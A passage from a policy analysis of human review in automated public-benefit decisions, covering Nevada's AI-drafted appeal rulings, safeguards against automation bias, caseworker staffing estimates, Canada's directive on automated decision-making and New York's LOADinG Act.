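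Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a finding of fact about how lenders behaved. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that people at the bank may well have taken part, but that this did not matter because they nearly always followed the score.

An agency therefore cannot safely assume that a caseworker's signature takes a case outside Article 22. If its caseworkers refuse almost everyone the system marks as ineligible, a court might treat the mark as the decision. The agency would then need a law that authorised automation and provided safeguards. In Ruth's case, such a ruling would also mean that opting out had never taken her out of automated processing.

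This is less certain for benefits than for loans, for two reasons. First, the Court of Justice stressed that three parties were involved, whereas a benefits agency may both run the software and employ the caseworker, so it can explain the whole decision itself. Second, a high rate of agreement could mean either that caseworkers defer to the system or that they check for themselves and reach the same answer. If an automated income test is usually right, caseworkers who check everybody's payslip will still agree with it almost every time, and their independence will show only in the cases it gets wrong.

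### Nevada's machine-drafted rulings

In Nevada, an official called a referee hears appeals against decisions on unemployment benefits, and all sides present evidence and testimony at the hearing. The referee used to write the ruling, but now a Google AI system reads the documents and the hearing transcript, checks the relevant law and drafts a ruling for the referee to approve. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) reports that hearings take place on Zoom and that the referee verifies the system's findings and the sections of law it cites.

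The referee still runs the hearing, judges whether witnesses are credible and signs the ruling, which is much more than checking a record. Referees who have just questioned a claimant may have made up their minds before they see the draft, and they can notice if the transcript is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, shows why that matters with an example in which transcription software makes more errors with some applicants than with others. The person present can ignore the AI's evaluation and assess the applicant independently. A referee who opens the draft two weeks and thirty hearings later may find that harder.

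The time savings are smaller than the headline figures suggest. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the system can produce a ruling in five minutes and that human review can add 10 to 30 minutes. Without AI, the work takes from 10 minutes to several hours. A ruling that used to take three hours might now take about half an hour, while a 10-minute ruling would take at least 15. An expert in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* objected that the process would save time only if the review was "very cursory". This is a fair worry about short cases but overstated for long ones, because drafting takes time even when the referee already knows the answer.

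Nevada's contract required the system to be right 90% of the time, as judged by state workers, and officials wanted to do somewhat better. At 90%, 1,000 appeals would produce 100 wrong drafts. If referees corrected 80 of them, the rate assumed in the SNAP simulation, they would issue 20 wrong rulings; if they corrected 30, they would issue 70. Either result would be an improvement only if referees make more mistakes than that in 1,000 rulings they write themselves.

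In tests on old appeals, the system sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed information in the documents. Christopher Sewell, head of the employment department, said his staff had fixed both problems. State Senator Skip Daly feared that referees would grow comfortable with the drafts, and Junggab Son, a computer scientist, warned that reviewers could trust them too much. State Senator Dina Neal objected that claimants' consent is not required. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, adds in The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster* that claimants cannot opt out, and that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will look like a bottleneck. *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide if people should receive*, a TechSpot post by midian182, raises the concern that courts may be unable to overturn a ruling based on an AI error.

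The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a technology award, reported that the tool had cut turnaround by up to 75%. But *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026), an Associated Press version of the story carried by Arab Times in March 2026, reported that the department was still preparing to use the tool on live appeals within weeks. The 75% therefore probably describes trials, not ordinary rulings. By March, Nevada had spent about $1.1 million of a planned $2.6 million, and the pandemic backlog that prompted the project had subsided. Driscoll's article, from later that spring, treats the tool as already in use. The award entry does not report how often referees change a draft, which is the figure that would do most to settle the argument.

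### Safeguards for an independent judgement

Agencies can do several things to make a reviewer more than a signatory. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | What experiments add |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the output until the person has recorded a view | Automation bias and anchoring | None of the experiments above isolates its effect |
| A reviewer with no part in the first decision | Defending one's own mistake | None of the experiments above isolates its effect |
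| Written reasons | Agreeing without thinking | People who feel accountable examine decisions more thoroughly |
| Enough time for each case | Taking the quickest answer | Time pressure may increase over-reliance |
| Published reversal rates | Reviews that never change anything | None of the experiments above isolates its effect |

*Computer Says No* and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) summarise the earlier studies that produced the findings on accountability. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also reports the finding on time pressure. In the Dutch police experiment, better explanations made no difference to trust. TechRepublic reports that taking an implicit bias test before seeing the AI's recommendations changed hiring choices by 13%, but such a test addresses prejudice and would not have helped anyone spot Ruth's duplicate.

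Hiding the output is the most direct protection, and an agency can combine it with either right. After an opt-out, the agency can leave the software off or lock its result until the caseworker has entered a decision. On appeal, the reviewer could read the claim and any new evidence before seeing the refusal. A Nevada referee could write down the outcome and main findings at the end of the hearing, before opening the draft. This would take a few minutes, and any difference between the note and the ruling would show where the draft had changed the referee's mind. The software can still be useful after the human has reached a decision, since a disagreement between the two is a good reason to review the case again.

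*Goldberg* required that the reviewer in a welfare hearing not have taken part in the first decision. That rule makes sense when an official made the decision, but it is much less useful when a machine did, because nearly everyone at the agency then meets it. For automated decisions, it would be more useful to require that the reviewer be independent of the managers who run the system.

Requiring written reasons encourages independent judgement only if agreeing with the system takes as much effort as disagreeing. Under an arrangement like the one described for Avola, where disagreeing takes more effort, the requirement discourages it. Nevada raises a different problem, because if the AI writes the reasons, a well-argued ruling no longer shows that a person thought about the case. A few sentences in the referee's own words about the evidence that mattered most would be better proof. California's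 rules for businesses at least require the reviewer to consider what the affected person submits, though they don't require written reasons for the result.

Time is easier to check, because an agency can record how long each file stays open and ask questions about a reviewer who upholds 50 refusals in an hour. A minimum time doesn't guarantee a thorough review, since reviewers can leave a file open while they do something else. But if the budget allows only three minutes per appeal, even conscientious staff can't review appeals thoroughly.

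Published reversal rates would expose a reviewer or office that never changes a decision. But they are a poor measure of errors, and an office under pressure to look independent could overturn a few easy cases. An agency could test whether its officials notice errors by adding invented claims with known mistakes, such as two identical payroll entries from the same warehouse, to their ordinary workload. Officials would see the system's answer on some of these claims but not on others. The share of mistakes they catch would be a much better measure than the reversal rate, and the difference between the two groups would show how much the system's answer influences them.

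## How many caseworkers each form requires

An agency can estimate how many people it needs for careful human decisions from the number of cases and the time each one takes:

**staff = cases reaching a person × hours per case ÷ working hours per year**

All the figures in this example are invented. An agency makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, and 20% of them are adverse. A caseworker needs three hours to decide a case from start to finish and has 1,500 working hours a year after holidays, sickness and training. A fresh decision on appeal takes four hours, because the reviewer must also read and answer the objection. A record check takes half an hour.

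| Arrangement | Cases reaching a person | Hours per case | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers decide everything | 1,000,000 | 3 | 2,000 |
| A caseworker decides before any refusal | 200,000 | 3 | 400 |
| Fresh decision, 20% of those refused appeal | 40,000 | 4 | 107 |
| Opt-out, 2% use it | 20,000 | 3 | 40 |
| Fresh decision, 5% of those refused appeal | 10,000 | 4 | 27 |
| Opt-out, 0.2% use it | 2,000 | 3 | 4 |
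| Record check, 5% of those refused appeal | 10,000 | 0.5 | 3 |

If 2% of claimants opt out and 5% of those refused appeal, the opt-out needs more staff than appeals do. If more than 7.5% of those refused appeal, deciding their cases afresh takes more than the 40 staff the opt-out needs. Americans appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024, and at that rate the agency would need 61 reviewers.

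Record checks need few staff even if many people appeal. If a fifth of those refused appealed, 13 people could do all the half-hour checks, and none of them would need to know how to decide a claim. A re-run needs hardly anyone. An agency with only a small complaints team can therefore run a shallow appeal, but not a thorough one.

### Hours per case

The number of caseworkers needed depends as much on the hours each case takes as on the number of cases, but agencies seldom publish those hours. German tax officials often have less than 20 minutes for an employee's return. At 20 minutes per case, 222 caseworkers could decide all of the agency's million cases, and if 2% of people opted out, their cases would need only four or five caseworkers. In Nevada, writing an appeal ruling without AI took from 10 minutes to several hours, not counting the hearing.

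Small changes in the time each case takes add up at this scale. Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* cites research from the Alan Turing Institute, which estimated that saving one minute on each of the British central government's complex but repetitive transactions, about 143 million a year, would free 1,200 person-years of work. In the invented agency, one extra minute on every decision would require 11 more people.

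Surveys of human oversight don't show how many caseworkers each form requires. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), from the British data protection regulator (ICO), reports that 84% of organisations using AI say they check automated outputs and 67% report significant checking, but neither percentage measures how long staff spend on each case.

Better tools can also reduce the number of staff needed while leaving the decision to a person. Among more than 5,000 customer support agents, an AI assistant raised productivity by 14% on average. If caseworkers gained as much, 35 of them could do the work of 40. The comparison is loose, though, because a caseworker may have to wait a week for an employer to send a payslip, and better tools wouldn't shorten that wait.

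### Enough skill for every kind of case

The formula measures workload, but an opt-out also requires someone who can decide whatever case arrives. Suppose the agency handles 12 kinds of claim, from rent subsidies to survivors' pensions, and a caseworker can keep up with the rules for three of them. If 0.2% of claimants opt out, four caseworkers can handle the workload, but only one of them can decide each kind of claim. When the caseworker who handles rent subsidies is ill, nobody can decide those claims. Having two people for each kind takes eight caseworkers, twice as many as the workload justifies.

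When few people opt out, the number of caseworkers depends more on the variety of claims than on the number of requests. The agency could give the eight caseworkers other work to fill their time, or share them with another agency that has similar rules. It could also keep only four, but then some people who opt out will get a caseworker who has never decided a claim like theirs.

A reviewer making a fresh decision on appeal needs the same range of knowledge, but starts with a file and usually a specific complaint. A reviewer who reads Ruth's note that she has only one job knows where to look, while a caseworker who receives her claim after an opt-out has to find the problem without such a note.

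Yearly averages also hide surges. If a faulty update led to 10,000 extra appeals in one month, deciding them afresh would take 40,000 hours. Each reviewer works about 125 hours a month, so finishing within a month would take 320 extra people. The existing 27 reviewers would need about a year, even if they set aside all their other appeals. Opt-outs are probably steadier, but a newspaper story about wrong refusals could push their share from 2% to 10%, and the agency would need 200 caseworkers instead of 40.

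### What each job involves

Some of the work disappears if people only review decisions. The table compares four skills.

| Skill | Caseworker after an opt-out | Reviewer making a fresh decision | Clerk doing a record check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake: helping people state their claim and noticing what the form missed | Needed whenever the form is unclear | Needed for the objection and new evidence | Hardly needed |
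| Fact-finding: asking for documents, questioning people, resolving conflicts between records | Needed for the whole claim | Needed, mostly for disputed facts | Not needed |
| Discretion: judging matters the rules leave open, such as whether an excuse is reasonable | Needed wherever the rules allow it | Needed, without deferring to the first result | Little needed beyond spotting an obvious mistake |
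| Legal review: deciding whether the agency has read the law correctly | Basic knowledge, with advice on hard points | Often needed, especially in a tribunal | Comparison with the rulebook |

Ruth needs fact-finding most. The 11-year-old in Brazil had a representative who misread a question about family relationships. That child needed someone good at intake, who would have noticed that the answer made no sense for a child.

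Intake is among the easiest work to automate. According to the Manhattan Institute, a union in Nassau County, New York, complained in September 2025 that the district attorney's office was using automated systems to enter cases, and that union members who had done this work were losing overtime. Automating data entry may also remove a check, because staff who enter cases by hand see forms that don't fit people's circumstances and may ask about them.

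Appeals have an advantage over an opt-out because they provide legal review. A caseworker has to follow the agency's instructions, including unlawful ones such as Australia's income averaging, so an agency with a good opt-out would still need reviewers outside its own management.

### Where appeal officers come from

A newly automated agency can staff its appeals unit with its former caseworkers. They know the rules, have spoken to thousands of claimants and may have seen a double payroll entry before. The unit could work well for years, and the agency might conclude that it no longer needs first-line caseworkers.

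If one in ten of the 27 reviewers leaves each year, the agency needs about three replacements. A staff of 2,000 caseworkers could supply them easily, and the 40 who handle opt-outs probably could too. Without first-line posts, the agency would have to train newcomers on appeals alone. They would see only disputed refusals, so they would get little practice with ordinary valid claims and might be poor at recognizing them.

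Outside tribunals can recruit lawyers or doctors to weigh evidence and interpret the law, but they may still depend on the agency to collect payslips or check an address. If nobody at the agency can do that any more, the tribunal either does it itself or decides without the evidence.

An agency could keep caseworkers in practice by having them decide a random 1% of claims by hand. In the example, this would take 20 caseworkers, whether or not anyone opted out or appealed. They would see a representative mix of claims, and the agency could also use their decisions to estimate the software's error rate.

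A medical study offers some evidence that skill can decline even when people keep working. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced software that points out possible growths in the bowel. It included only examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

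The fall of six percentage points may have had other causes. The study was observational. Different patients came in the two periods, and nobody assigned doctors at random to use the software. The centres also did many more examinations after the change, and a busier doctor may miss more. Even if the software caused the whole fall, the result may not apply to caseworkers. Colonoscopy depends on noticing something on a moving image within seconds, while caseworkers can put a file aside, look up a rule and ask a colleague.

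The loss of skill may be worse in casework, however, because the Polish doctors were still doing colonoscopies, some of them without the software, whereas a caseworker whose post disappears stops deciding claims altogether. Benefit rules also change, so someone who returned after five years would have to learn new rules as well as recover old habits. The study is a good reason to test officials' skills regularly, but an agency can't use it to predict how quickly its own caseworkers would lose theirs.

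### A human decision before every refusal

A legislature could require a caseworker to decide any claim before it is refused, whether or not the claimant requests this. The software would grant the straightforward claims and pass the rest, including Ruth's, to a caseworker.

In the example this takes 400 caseworkers, ten times as many as the opt-out needs when 2% use it, but 1,600 fewer than deciding everything by hand. It also keeps staff practised in fact-finding for every kind of claim the agency refuses, and provides a pool of people who could later hear appeals.

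The number of caseworkers needed depends heavily on how often the software would refuse claims. Brazil's software refused 280,231 claims in the first half of 2025. If each human decision took three hours, deciding those claims would have required about 1,120 caseworkers. An agency that needed so many might adjust its software to grant more doubtful claims. That could help people like Ruth, but it would also cause overpayments, which the agency might later try to reclaim.

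The agency could also easily weaken the requirement. If caseworkers spend ten minutes confirming each refusal the system proposes, the agency needs 22 people instead of 400, and Ruth may be no better off. The agency could also classify claims with doubtful data as "incomplete" and close them without formally refusing anyone. To prevent this, a legislature would have to treat closing such a claim as a refusal.

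### Canada's rule for high-impact systems

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which first took effect in 2019, binds federal departments. It sorts automated systems into four levels by their likely effect on people. Systems at levels I and II can decide without direct human involvement, but at levels III and IV the 2023 text requires humans to intervene at specific points and make the final decision.

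This applies to approvals as well as refusals. If the invented agency's system were at level III, a person would have to make the final decision in all one million cases. At three hours per case, the agency would still need all 2,000 of its caseworkers. But the directive sets no minimum time, and the system may assist the official. At five minutes per case, 56 people could sign all the decisions.

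A department sets the level itself by answering a questionnaire. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a score of 51% to 75% puts a system at level III, and a higher score puts it at level IV. Adopting the safeguards that the directive requires does not lower the level, so a department can't avoid the human decision by promising training. But that requirement gives it a reason to score the system below 51%. Button, a company that sells digital services to governments, points out that nobody independently verifies these assessments.

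The directive has changed since 2023, but it still seems to require a human decision at levels III and IV. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of proposed amendments, kept that requirement. The draft added that people must review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, and be able to override them. It also proposed recurring training at both levels, whereas the 2023 text required recurring courses only at level IV. Button says human intervention is still mandatory from level III, and that older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the updated directive. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the same account of the human decision, but cites the 2023 text.

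The 2023 directive required departments to plan for a higher-impact system becoming unavailable, but the 2024 draft dropped this requirement. A department might have met it with a backup server, but one that planned to continue by hand would have needed staff who could do the work.

Even the current rule might not help Ruth. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes systems that automate calculations or apply straightforward criteria set in law, such as a minimum age of 18. An income limit of $1,800 looks much the same, so the department would have a good argument that the directive doesn't apply, though Ruth might reply that deciding whether two payroll entries belong to one job takes judgement. The directive also doesn't apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, which handles federal taxes.

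### Refusals in Canada's visa system

Canada's immigration department already uses software that can find visa applicants eligible but leaves every refusal to an officer. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined this system, which sorts visitor visa applications from abroad. The department rated it at level II, so the directive did not require a human to make the final decision, but the department's own design does. When the software finds that an applicant meets the eligibility rules, an officer still screens the application on other grounds and makes the final decision.

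According to the department's assessment, officers don't know the rules the software uses to sort applications and don't see its analysis. This should protect them from automation bias.

Officers can still rush their own work. Since 2018 the department has used another tool, Chinook, which condenses application files into summaries. Immigration lawyers complained that some officers relied on these summaries instead of reading whole applications, and that refusals used standard wording with little connection to the evidence. The department replies that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, isn't AI and makes no decisions.

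Das and colleagues also read online discussions among applicants. One person wrote that Canada had refused a friend a transit visa because his money was "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". The friend had reported C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Online posts are not a fair sample of applicants, and the officer may have had information that the post left out. But if the account is accurate, requiring an officer did not give the traveller a sensible decision or a useful explanation.

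Staffing may become tighter. Button reports that Canada's 2025 budget planned to cut about 40,000 federal posts. The directive doesn't prevent a department from responding to such cuts by giving officials less time per case, and the department can still comply with the rule on human decisions.

### New York protects the employees

New York State tried to require human review of automated decisions, but its law ended up guaranteeing jobs instead. The Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government (LOADinG) Act became law on 21 December 2024. It allowed state agencies to use automated systems for public benefits only under "continued and operational meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained to use it, and have the authority to approve, deny or modify any decision.

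That version would have covered Ruth, because it included software that applies predefined rules and listed housing assistance among the benefits. But it would not necessarily have given her a caseworker. The definition concerned review and control of the decision-making process, so a small team that monitored the system and could change any result might have satisfied it without opening her file.

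New York never had to answer this question because an amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in February 2025 removed the human review requirement, as the newsletter Byte Back reported. The New York State Senate's text of the amendment strikes out both the requirement and its definition. In December 2025 the state restored a weaker form of human review as part of a duty to assess automated systems, then repealed it in February 2026. The Manhattan Institute traces these changes and notes that neither version of the requirement ever bound an agency.

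The surviving protections for employees bar agencies from using AI in ways that cause employees to lose their positions or that reduce their regular hours, wages or benefits. Agencies also may not transfer duties that employees now perform to an AI system. The 2026 New York State Senate bill extends these protections to counties, cities, towns, villages and school districts. The protections expire on 1 July 2028.

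If the invented agency were in New York and its 2,000 caseworkers still decided every claim, it could not hand their existing duties to a model that had learned from past cases. In principle, this rule would preserve far more caseworkers than either an opt-out or an appeal. But it doesn't cover basic automation or systems that follow simple preset rules, so the agency might still automate Ruth's income test. The first version of the Act also barred agencies from giving AI duties that employees would ordinarily perform in the future, but the state deleted this in February 2025. An agency could therefore fully automate a new benefit from the start, because no caseworkers would have existing duties to protect.

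The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that opposes the protections, argues that they make government slower and more expensive for the sake of public employees. It says an agency can't easily avoid them by waiting for staff to retire, because the law bars transferring the work even if nobody loses a job. It found no formal disputes under the Act so far, and no court or agency has interpreted terms such as "displacement", so it is unclear how strictly the rules will apply.

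The criticism has some merit, because keeping 2,000 posts would cost far more than the 67 needed for both an opt-out used by 2% and fresh decisions for 5% of those refused. New York's rules also protect employees without giving claimants a right to reach them. Still, an agency that has kept its caseworkers could introduce an opt-out or a thorough appeal quickly, without first having to recruit and train people.

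### Wording that makes an agency keep caseworkers

Legislators who want either right to keep trained people in place would have to write several things into it:

- **A fresh decision.** An appeal clause should name this depth of review, which raises the number of reviewers in the example from 3 to 27.
- **Authority to investigate and to change the result.** The reviewer or caseworker should be able to ask for documents, contact employers, overrule the system and correct its data. According to *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, the European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence, training and authority. EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, adds that the organisation has to support them with suitable practices and technical safeguards.
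- **A time limit for the decision itself.** A deadline for replying, like the 21 days in the Cayman Islands, can be met with a letter. A deadline for deciding makes the agency keep enough staff for busy months, provided that the law also fixes the depth of review. Otherwise the agency could meet the deadline by reading less.
- **Staffing reports.** The Blueprint wanted figures on requests and waiting times. An agency should also publish how many caseworkers it has for each kind of claim and how long they spend on a case. New York's comptroller found in 2025 that the state had no process for monitoring compliance with its own policy on human oversight.
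- **No hardship waiver.** The law should not copy the exception for undue hardship in the American memo of 2024.

An opt-out law needs one more clause, because even with all the provisions above, an agency could still have only four caseworkers if hardly anyone uses the right. The law could require at least two people competent to decide each kind of claim, however few requests arrive. It could also require them to decide a regular sample of ordinary claims, so that they have recent practice when someone like Ruth asks for a caseworker.
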